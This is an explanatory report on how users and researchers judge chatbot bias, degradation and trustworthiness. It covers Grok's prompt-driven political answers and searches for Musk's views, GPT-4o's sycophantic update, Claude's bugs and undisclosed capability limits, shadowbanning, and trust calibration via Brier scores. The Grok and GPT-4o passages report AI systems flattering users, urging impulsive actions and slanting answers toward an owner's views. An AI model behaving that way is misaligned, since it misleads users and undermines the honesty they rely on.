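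Switching off part of a system is a more direct test of cause, but people can read too much into the result. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 races. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. This suggests Grok usually needs to search before it will name a candidate. It doesn't show that the search results cause the Republican lean, because the model also selects what to search for and which results to use.

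### Grok and its owner's views

On 14 May 2025, Grok began responding to X users' unrelated questions by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had amplified. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The effect was clear without an audit, because a working chatbot would almost never answer a baseball question this way.

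xAI soon confirmed the cause. Somebody had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, and the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the company's words as Gizmodo quotes them. The statement also settles part of the question of intent, since whoever wrote the instruction wanted a political response. (They presumably didn't want it in replies about baseball, which gave the game away within hours.) xAI called the change unauthorised but did not say who had made it, so outsiders could not judge whether anyone senior had wanted it. The company had given much the same explanation in February, when users found the instruction that protected Musk and Trump.

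In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, which he describes in *Grok* (2025). He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". This looks like proof to anyone who believes that a chatbot is its owner's mouthpiece.

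Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok's system prompt, which told it to look for sources representing all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. Another user who asked the original question reported that Grok had searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

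Other experts were less sure. One told the Associated Press that the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok", according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Four days after Willison's post, xAI gave nearly the same explanation as his. It added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and said that following them was not "the desired policy", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. The users were right about the effect, but probably wrong if they thought someone had ordered it. Outsiders still can't rule out that something in Grok's training encouraged the behaviour.

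The evidence of deliberate steering is much stronger for other changes to Grok that summer. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused the shift.

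Musk had also said in public what he wanted. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern of his. Here there is good evidence for all three claims (effect, cause and intent), though the steering only partly worked, as Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

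After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which should make claims about cause easier to check. But the published record has gaps. In July, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic replies on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people, and Willison could not find that line in the history of published prompts. A prompt is also only one way to shape an answer. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed.

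### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so even with access to the training records, OpenAI was not certain of the cause.

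OpenAI says it did not want the model to flatter users, and its published rules for the model discourage sycophancy. But expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

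If OpenAI's account is true, users who thought the company had set out to make ChatGPT flatter people were wrong, but those who thought it flattered them because the company had trained it to please were nearly right. The account is fairly believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, which could have left out the testers' complaint if it only wanted an excuse. The conduct it describes is closer to the recklessness that Baron counts as manipulation than to a plan, although the complaint was vague and OpenAI reversed the update within days.

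### Degraded answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling it to save computing power. On 9 September, in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic confirmed that bugs had affected some answers since 5 August, but denied ever weakening its models on purpose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's longer report of 17 September, which described three bugs. One misrouted requests and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the text as the model produced it. The third was a fault in the software that translates code for the chips.

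Users had detected a real decline that Anthropic could not see at first. The company's own tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, according to a passage of the report that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*.

A true statement about cause can give too much reassurance about effect. In April 2024, an Anthropic employee answered complaints about Claude 3 by saying that the model file had not changed since launch and that every server ran the same software (Willison, 2024). Those complaints may well have been mistaken, but the 2025 bugs were in the systems that run the model, and they damaged answers without any change to the model itself.

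Complaints returned in spring 2026, when users and some competitors alleged that Anthropic was degrading Claude because it lacked computing power (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and related products. One contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful. Anthropic made the other two deliberately, lowering the default amount of reasoning and later telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more.

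Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable, and the company accepted this to shorten waits and help users stay within their usage limits. It repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. The accuracy of that claim depends on whether choosing faster, slightly worse answers counts as degrading a model.

In June 2026, Anthropic did weaken some answers on purpose without telling users. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, gave less effective help with requests related to cutting-edge AI development, which the company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the policy was in a paragraph of a 319-page document, and that Anthropic dropped the secrecy and apologised the day after the release. Nobody disputed the effect, the cause or that the act was deliberate,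 so people argued about the motive. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because people can probe visible ones, so visible limits take longer to build. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. The episode makes Anthropic's general denials less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the bugs of 2025 were a cover story.

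### Shadowbanning and the power to deny

Users and companies sometimes disagree about what a word means as much as about the facts. Shadowbanning originally meant hiding a person's posts from everyone else, but many people now use the word for any undisclosed cut in a post's reach. Platforms generally deny shadowbanning in the older sense (Inforrm, 2022), but most admit to reducing the visibility of some content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing". Yet *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) lists Facebook, which owned Instagram, as one of the two platforms that have most clearly acknowledged reducing the reach of "borderline" content.

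Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2023) argues that a platform's denials of shadowbanning can lead people to doubt sound observations, and calls this "black box gaslighting". Because only the platform can see inside its algorithm, people treat it as the authority on how the algorithm works. The platform can use that authority to undermine users' confidence in what they know and make their criticism look less credible. Cotter drew on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on posts, blogs and videos about the dispute.

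The argument fits best when a platform has reduced someone's reach but denies shadowbanning in a sense the user didn't mean. It can't prove that any particular influencer was right, because a fall in views looks much the same whether the platform demoted a post or people just didn't like it. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* describes this difficulty. And if users treat every denial as gaslighting, even an honest denial can never count in a platform's favour. Cotter does not go that far, and argues only that platforms hold part of the truth and that users' understanding has value too.

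*Making sense of glitches* goes further, arguing that these incidents happen too regularly and systematically for platforms to excuse them as technical malfunctions. Regularity is good evidence of a real effect, but it doesn't rule out a malfunction. A filter that misclassifies dance videos as pornography will hide the same people's posts every week, even if nobody intends it. But if the platform knows about the mistake and leaves it in place, calling it a "glitch" soon becomes dishonest.

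### TikTok's outage in January 2026

In January 2026, a new company took over TikTok's US business. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each held 15%, and the company planned to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *TikTok US Blames Power Outage for Glitches After Landmark Deal* (2026) reports that within days, millions of Americans could not post videos or see up-to-date view counts. Some users concluded that the new owners were censoring videos that mentioned Jeffrey Epstein or criticised Trump or the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

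TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre, which it said had caused "a cascading systems failure". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed content critical of Trump but did not elaborate, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026).

Everyone agreed that something had gone wrong on TikTok. They disputed whether posts critical of Trump fared worse than others, and the evidence users shared could not establish that. Users compared CNN's view counts with those from earlier in the week, and pointed out that the Democratic Party's videos had gone from millions of views to none (The Deep Dive, 2026). But TikTok said one of the bugs temporarily showed creators zero views even if people had watched their videos, according to the Free Speech Center.

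A fair test would compare videos critical of Trump with videos that supported him, and with cookery videos, all posted in the same few hours by accounts of similar size. If the power cut caused the drop in views, all three kinds should have lost views about equally and recovered together. If only the critical videos lost views, a power cut would be a poor explanation. Even if the power cut was real, someone could have suppressed posts during it. The change of owners gave people a reason to suspect a motive, but a motive would not show that anyone had suppressed posts.

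### Phones that seem to listen

Many people believe that their phones listen to their conversations so that companies can target adverts at them. This theory offers a mechanism and a motive, but there is little evidence of the effect. In 2019 the security firm Wandera left an iPhone and a Samsung phone in a room where adverts for cat and dog food played for half an hour, kept a matching pair in a silent room, and repeated this over three days. No adverts for pet food appeared on the phones exposed to the sound, and their data and battery use did not rise significantly. The test was small, with only four phones and one kind of product.

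In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) examined 17,260 Android apps for secret recording. They analysed the apps' code, used a program to operate many of them, and recorded what the apps sent over the internet. They found no app secretly sending out sound from the microphone, but some sent pictures or video of the screen to other companies without telling the user. The method could have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. Voice assistants also sometimes record people by accident.

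In 2023, 404 Media reported that the American company Cox Media Group was advertising a service called "Active Listening", which the company said could target people based on their everyday conversations. The company later denied listening to any conversations. The sales pitch is good evidence that someone in advertising was interested in eavesdropping, but it does little to show that anyone was doing it.

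Coincidence can account for many of these experiences. If there is a 1% chance each day that an advert matches something a person has just talked about, that person has a 97% chance of at least one match in a year. The real figure is probably higher, because companies already know a lot about what people search for, where they go and what they buy. People may also sometimes talk about a product because they have already seen an advert for it without really noticing.

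### What users notice and what companies know

Users can be very good at detecting changes in a chatbot. Together they try it on far more tasks than its developer can test, and many can compare its current behaviour with months of past use. People who think their phone listens to them to choose adverts have no such baseline, because nobody knows how many matching adverts they would see if it weren't listening. Anthropic thanked users in both 2025 and 2026 for detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

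But these are cases where the users were right. Companies write long reports when they find a fault and rarely when they find none, so nobody knows how many complaints of decline are mistaken. Anthropic said the first reports in March 2026 were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. People who have read that Claude is getting worse may also pay more attention to its mistakes.

Users are worse at judging the cause, because a bug, a lower reasoning setting and a secret cost cut can all produce the same careless answer. Good records help. Nolan describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude Code had begun to read less of the surrounding material before editing files, and linked this to a reduction in the model's reasoning. An Anthropic executive replied that at least part of the apparent reduction was only a change in what the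 tool displayed. But Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March, so the analysis was probably at least partly right about the cause.

Companies can find the cause far more easily than outsiders because they have the code and the logs. They also have an interest in blaming a bug, since it would damage their reputation less than deliberate bias. A company's explanation is more credible if outsiders can check its details, if it admits something embarrassing and if the problem stops after the repair it describes. xAI's explanation of the searches for Musk's views meets these criteria fairly well, because Willison had independently reached much the same conclusion. TikTok's explanation gave outsiders much less to check.

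### Whether intent matters if the harm is the same

The intent behind a bad answer may seem irrelevant to someone harmed by it. If a chatbot praises a person for stopping their medication, they are in the same danger whether the developer planned the flattery or failed to test for it. Insisting on proof of intent can also protect careless companies, because outsiders rarely see the evidence. Evidence of the effect is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer today.

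Intent matters more for predicting what will happen next. A person who slants answers on purpose may try again after a scandal, use a less visible method and move on to other subjects. If a bug caused the slant, a good repair can end it. Users who wrongly think a bug was deliberate may therefore distrust a system for too long and on too many subjects. If they instead take deliberate slanting for a bug, they may trust the system again as soon as the company announces a fix.

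Repeated accidents are a reason for distrust too. Twice in about three months, xAI blamed unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt. After the second, users had good reason to expect a third, whether or not anyone in charge had intended the first two.

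## What it means for trust to be calibrated

Trust is calibrated when people trust a system about as much as it deserves. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories, where too much trust and too little had both done damage. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

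Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation where that individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. They use three properties to describe how well someone's trust fits a system:

- Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and distrust falls short of them.
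- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in ability. If a system is excellent at one job and poor at another, and a person trusts it almost equally on both, their trust has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or time. Trust with low functional specificity reflects the system as a whole, and trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes in it.

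A user who trusts ChatGPT equally on every question has low functional specificity. A user whose trust did not change during ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 had low temporal specificity.

People seem to have poor resolution when they judge single answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed each of 122 people in the United States a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants would have been more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. In a further experiment, longer explanations made people more confident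 but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% of the questions right. The models were also much weaker than today's, though the mistakes that better models still make aren't necessarily easier to spot.

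### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust and reliance are properties of the user. Trust affects reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a machine and still not use it, because they are short of time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they distrust if they have nothing better.

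In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI. They favour defining reliance as appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well, but only because the system is good. They conclude that measures of trust don't show whether people's reliance is appropriate, so a rise or fall in surveyed trust in chatbots can't show whether people are using them more sensibly.

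Even well-judged trust may not improve decisions. Steyvers and colleagues separately analyzed cases where the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. In these cases, people were better at telling which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

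### Trust in competence and trust in goodwill

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the job. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether their aims fit the user's. These correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence when people judge each other.

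These grounds correspond fairly well to the claims in an accusation of bias. An effect claim concerns performance, a cause claim concerns process, and an intent claim concerns purpose. Lee and See add that people infer one ground from another. People may work out how a machine operates from what it does, and what its designer wanted from how it operates, or they may reason in the opposite direction. The Instagram user who inferred from the company's profit motive how it ranks posts reasoned from purpose to process.

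A user may reasonably trust a chatbot's arithmetic and doubt its account of its maker. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested were accurate and appropriately confident on mathematics, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly on both measures. The user can also check a sum, and nobody gains if it is wrong. If the user asks whether the chatbot's maker handles personal data responsibly, the maker has an interest in the answer, could have influenced it during training, and holds most of the facts. The answer may still be fair, but the user would probably never find out if it weren't, which is reason enough for some doubt.

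People who doubt a company's motives should distrust its chatbot only where those motives could affect the answer. A company that wants to look good, for example, has no reason to make its chatbot get a pasta recipe wrong. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) takes a broader view. It suggests that people think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople who work for whoever deploys them, and argues that fluency and apparent empathy win trust that the system hasn't earned. The comparison suits shopping advice, especially now that chatbots carry advertising. It is less helpful for a chemistry question, because a salesperson who wants customers to come back usually has to get the facts right. The paper does not measure how often a chatbot's aims conflict with its users' interests, and it calls for research on the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and how they behave.

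### How to score trust

If users express their trust in an answer as a probability that it is sound, anyone who later learns which answers were sound can score that trust. The usual method is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and is common in weather forecasting:

Brier score = average of (outcome − trust)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer was sound and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts, which Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a simpler way:

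Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, put all the answers that received the same level of trust into one group.

- Reliability is the average of (share of sound answers in the group − trust in the group)², with larger groups counting for more. Despite the name, a lower figure is better, and zero means that trust matched the facts at every level.
- Resolution is the average of (share of sound answers in the group − share of sound answers overall)², weighted in the same way. A higher figure is better. It is zero if the groups are all equally sound, because the user's levels of trust then separate nothing.
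- Uncertainty is the share of sound answers overall × the share of unsound ones. It depends on the chatbot and the questions, and the user's trust has no effect on it.

Suppose that half of a user's questions are about spreadsheet formulas, where the chatbot's answers are sound 95% of the time, and half are about local planning rules, where they are sound 60% of the time. Overall, 77.5% of the answers are sound, so uncertainty is 0.775 × 0.225, or 0.174. Here is how five users would score, on average:

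| User | Trust on formulas | Trust on planning | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fits trust to the topic | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.144 |
| Has the right average throughout | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0.174 |
| Believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Has the topics backwards | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.266 |
| Distrusts everything | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.315 |

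(The last digits don't always add up, because of rounding.)

The user whose trust is 0.775 on every topic is calibrated on average, but trusts the formulas too little and the planning advice too much. Fitting trust to each topic improves the score to 0.144, and the whole gain comes from resolution. The user who has the topics backwards gets the same resolution, because Murphy's term depends on whether a user separates the topics, regardless of which one they trust more. Their mistake affects the reliability term instead.

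Blanket distrust does worst here, worse even than total trust, though it may feel safer to a wary user. Because this chatbot is usually right, trust of 0.4 is further from its overall accuracy than trust of 1. If fewer than 70% of its answers were sound, trust of 0.4 would score better than total trust.

According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the sizes of these components are often hard to interpret. Even an improvement of 0.03 can make a large difference to what people do. Suppose users check every answer that they trust less than 0.8. The user whose trust is 0.775 for both topics has to check everything, while the user who fits trust to the topic checks only the planning advice, which is half the work, and misses only the 5% of formulas that are wrong. If they checked only answers they trusted less than 0.7, the user with uniform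 trust would check nothing and would act on planning advice that is wrong 40% of the time.

Even the best-calibrated user in the table can't tell which of the planning answers are wrong, so avoiding the errors can mean rejecting many correct answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model whose confidence is well calibrated but ranks a right answer above a wrong one only 71% of the time. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. If people reading the answers rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, they would lose even more correct answers by rejecting those that look doubtful.

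### Contested values, rare harms and updates

Calculating a Brier score requires an outcome for every answer, but people don't agree on the outcomes for contested political questions. Suppose two users read the same 100 answers about abortion. One thinks an answer is fair if it gives both sides equal space, and counts 80 as fair. The other thinks it is fair if it gives more space to the better-supported arguments, and counts 40. Trust of 0.8 would be calibrated for the first user and trust of 0.4 for the second, and more data about the chatbot would not resolve their disagreement.

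Researchers can partly avoid disagreements about fairness by asking a narrower question, such as whether the chatbot refuses matching requests about two parties equally often. They can then score people's trust against the result, as long as everyone remembers that the researchers chose the measure. Even on abortion, users who disagree about whether an answer is fair can still agree about its plain factual errors.

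Trust in a company's goodwill is hard to score for another reason. A user can count how many of a chatbot's formulas work, but whether someone at xAI wanted a particular change to Grok's prompt is a single question, and outsiders may never learn the answer.

Averages also hide rare, severe harms. Suppose a chatbot's dosage advice is right 99.9% of the time and a user's trust rises from 99.9% to 100%. The user's expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.000001, yet a user who is completely certain has no reason ever to check a dose. What matters for reliance is the cost of a mistake as well as its probability. If checking always reveals the mistake, it is worthwhile when

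chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking

Suppose it takes one minute to check one of the spreadsheet formulas, which are wrong 5% of the time. If a wrong formula would waste ten minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, so the user can skip the check. If the formula is for a company's payroll and a mistake would take ten hours to fix, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so the user should check. The user trusts the formula equally in both cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes such stakes in its measurement by comparing people's results with the payoff that a rational decision-maker would expect in the same task. It separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to distinguish between cases.

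Calibrated trust also has to adjust as a chatbot changes. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that developers can alter a chatbot from one conversation to the next, even without a major update. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that caused a public outcry, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer.

Suppose a user has checked 200 answers and found 190 of them sound, which justifies 95% trust. Then an update cuts the share of sound answers to 80%. If 40 of the next 50 answers are sound, the user's full record still gives 92%. Counting only the latest 50 would give the right figure here, but a sample that small can easily be off by ten percentage points. Counting more answers makes trust steadier but slower to reflect changes. Users who don't know when the company changed the model can't tell how far back to count, and most users don't keep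 a record at all.

### Whether people can trust a chatbot or only rely on it

Many philosophers would say that this whole discussion has been about reliance rather than trust. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people can rely on objects but can trust only other people, and that the sign of real trust is the possibility of betrayal. The Conversation gives the example of someone who needs their tulips watered while on holiday. The owner might rightly feel betrayed by a friend who agreed to water them and carelessly let them die, but if an automatic sprinkler failed, it would be a mistake to feel betrayed rather than disappointed.

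Magnus applies this view to chatbots. When we take people at their word, we assume that they know what they are talking about and are sincere. On most accounts, knowledge requires belief, and sincerity requires being able to believe one thing and say another. Magnus argues that chatbots don't have beliefs in the usual sense, so it makes no sense to trust them the way we trust people.

People also believe plenty of things without trusting anyone in that sense, such as a shop's website when it says an item is out of stock. Magnus therefore asks whether the checks people use on unfamiliar websites would work on a chatbot, and finds problems with each:

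- A source's authority is no guide, because a chatbot has no concern for truth.
- An expert style is no guide either, because a chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not the physics is right.
- Plausibility helps a reader throw out absurd answers, but it can't confirm the others, because a chatbot doesn't mark the difference between a guess and an assertion.
- Testing the source on a familiar topic can mislead. ChatGPT could explain the philosophical problem of inductive risk quite well, then describe a closely related idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, and credit it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.
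- Comparing several sources works, but if the others are good, the reader hardly needs the chatbot.

Magnus concludes that it is unclear how people ought to use chatbots, without claiming to have proved that nobody should ever trust one. Some of the argument is dated. The inductive risk example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and many chatbots can now look up a source before they answer. Models can also distinguish guesses from assertions better than Magnus allows. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 earned a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than a human tester's 0.105. The warning about familiar topics has held up better, because it concerns resolution. A person who knows a lot about inductive risk probably knows something about related topics, but a reader can't assume the same of a chatbot.

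Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can trust objects as well as other people. Climbers trust their ropes, and everybody trusts the ground until an earthquake. In Nguyen's view, to trust something in this way is to rely on it and stop asking whether it will fail. People have to do this with many things because their time and attention are limited. When one of those things fails, they feel betrayed, much as they do when their own memory fails. Tallant agrees that people literally trust objects such as ladders.

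Nguyen's account describes many chatbot users well, including the 63 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who never opened an ordinary website to check an answer. But it doesn't show that they are right to trust chatbots this way. A 2021 New Statesman essay setting out the same view calls such open gateways into the mind "enormously efficient – and dangerous". Magnus cites Nguyen's account and argues that nobody should extend this kind of trust to a chatbot. Such trust also fits badly with temporal specificity, since people who have stopped questioning a chatbot's answers are unlikely to notice when an update makes them worse.

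Other philosophers look for a position in between. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they read a chatbot's output as meaningful statements, but that they can still gain knowledge from it. Donati (2025) argues that dealings with autonomous systems are morally more complex than reliance on an inanimate object, but are not genuine trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, such as a good record. Magnus doubts that a chatbot's record on one topic, or from last month, is such a basis. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how well a chatbot's past performance predicts its next answer, which researchers can measure.

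Who is right about the word "trust" hardly matters for calibration, because a Brier score can be used for predictions about a rope as well as predictions about a friend. It matters more for blame. On Katherine Hawley's account, which Nguyen summarises, to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. Companies can make commitments even if chatbots can't, so users who found gaps in the system prompts that xAI had promised to publish could reasonably feel that the company had let them down.

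## Perceived political slant compared with measured slant

Whether people distrust a chatbot's politics too much or too little depends on how slanted they think its answers are and how slanted the answers really are. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the main study of perceived slant, released in May 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers to 10,007 people in the United States without naming the models. Respondents made 180,126 assessments, comparing answers in pairs and saying which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and which side the bias favoured, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

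Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw this lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which they rated the least. They judged that OpenAI's o3 favoured the Democratic side on 27 of the 30 topics and neither side on the other three. In an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

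One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba said it should, because abolition "promotes fairness", and did not mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. Respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. It gave only one side's reasons, though everything in it may have been true.

Respondents rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI second for left-wing slant, although they didn't know which model had written the text. Anyone who believes that a chatbot shares its owner's politics would have expected the opposite. The researchers asked people to look for bias, which probably made them report more of it than they would notice in ordinary use, but that doesn't explain why they so often saw it on the same side.

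Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. People, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). People also rated the answers as better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and described the states as divided. Overall, neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more cautious tone, which can either remove a slant or hide it.

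### The hostile media effect

People with strong views tend to see balanced coverage as biased against them, which is known as the hostile media effect. In an experiment that the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper described in 1985, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television news about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the coverage favoured the other side.

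The effect does not fully explain the results for chatbots. It predicts that Republicans will see a left-wing slant and Democrats a right-wing one, but many Democrats also saw a left-wing slant. Party still affected how much slant people saw. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of five major models, but Democrats also saw it in three of them.

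A hypothetical example shows how to separate an answer's slant from the effect of party loyalty. Suppose Republicans score an answer at 0.20 towards the Democrats, and Democrats score it at 0.06. If loyalty shifts both groups' scores equally in opposite directions, the slant is 0.13, and loyalty adds 0.07 to the Republicans' score and subtracts 0.07 from the Democrats'. If loyalty distorts only the Republicans' score, the slant is 0.06. It could be lower only if something other than loyalty made Democrats overestimate the left-wing lean, such as having heard that chatbots are left-wing.

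No one seems to have directly tested the hostile media effect with chatbots. Researchers could show people from both parties an answer that independent judges considered balanced, telling some that a chatbot wrote it and others that a journalist did.

People can also mistake facts for slant. Hall told Harrison that a chatbot might seem biased simply because it sounds like someone just stating facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because most of their questions depended on values that facts can't settle, and because people from both parties saw slant on many topics. They planned to test questions with clear factual answers next. Until someone does, their findings offer little evidence about how people judge a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate change.

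### Measuring slant without users

Many auditors give models a questionnaire written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 statements and places each respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave this test and two others to 26 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten times each. About 96% of the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, and none landed on the economic right. Chance played a small part, since differences between models accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in scores.

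A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The compass's social scale barely correlated (0.05) with another test's measure of support for state authority, but correlated fairly strongly (−0.64) with that test's measure of cultural progressivism. A model that scores as libertarian on the compass may just be giving culturally progressive answers.

Left-leaning results also appear on questions from outside the United States. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test of several widely used models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on a quiz that had helped Danish voters choose a candidate in 2022. All of the models scored at or left of the centre.

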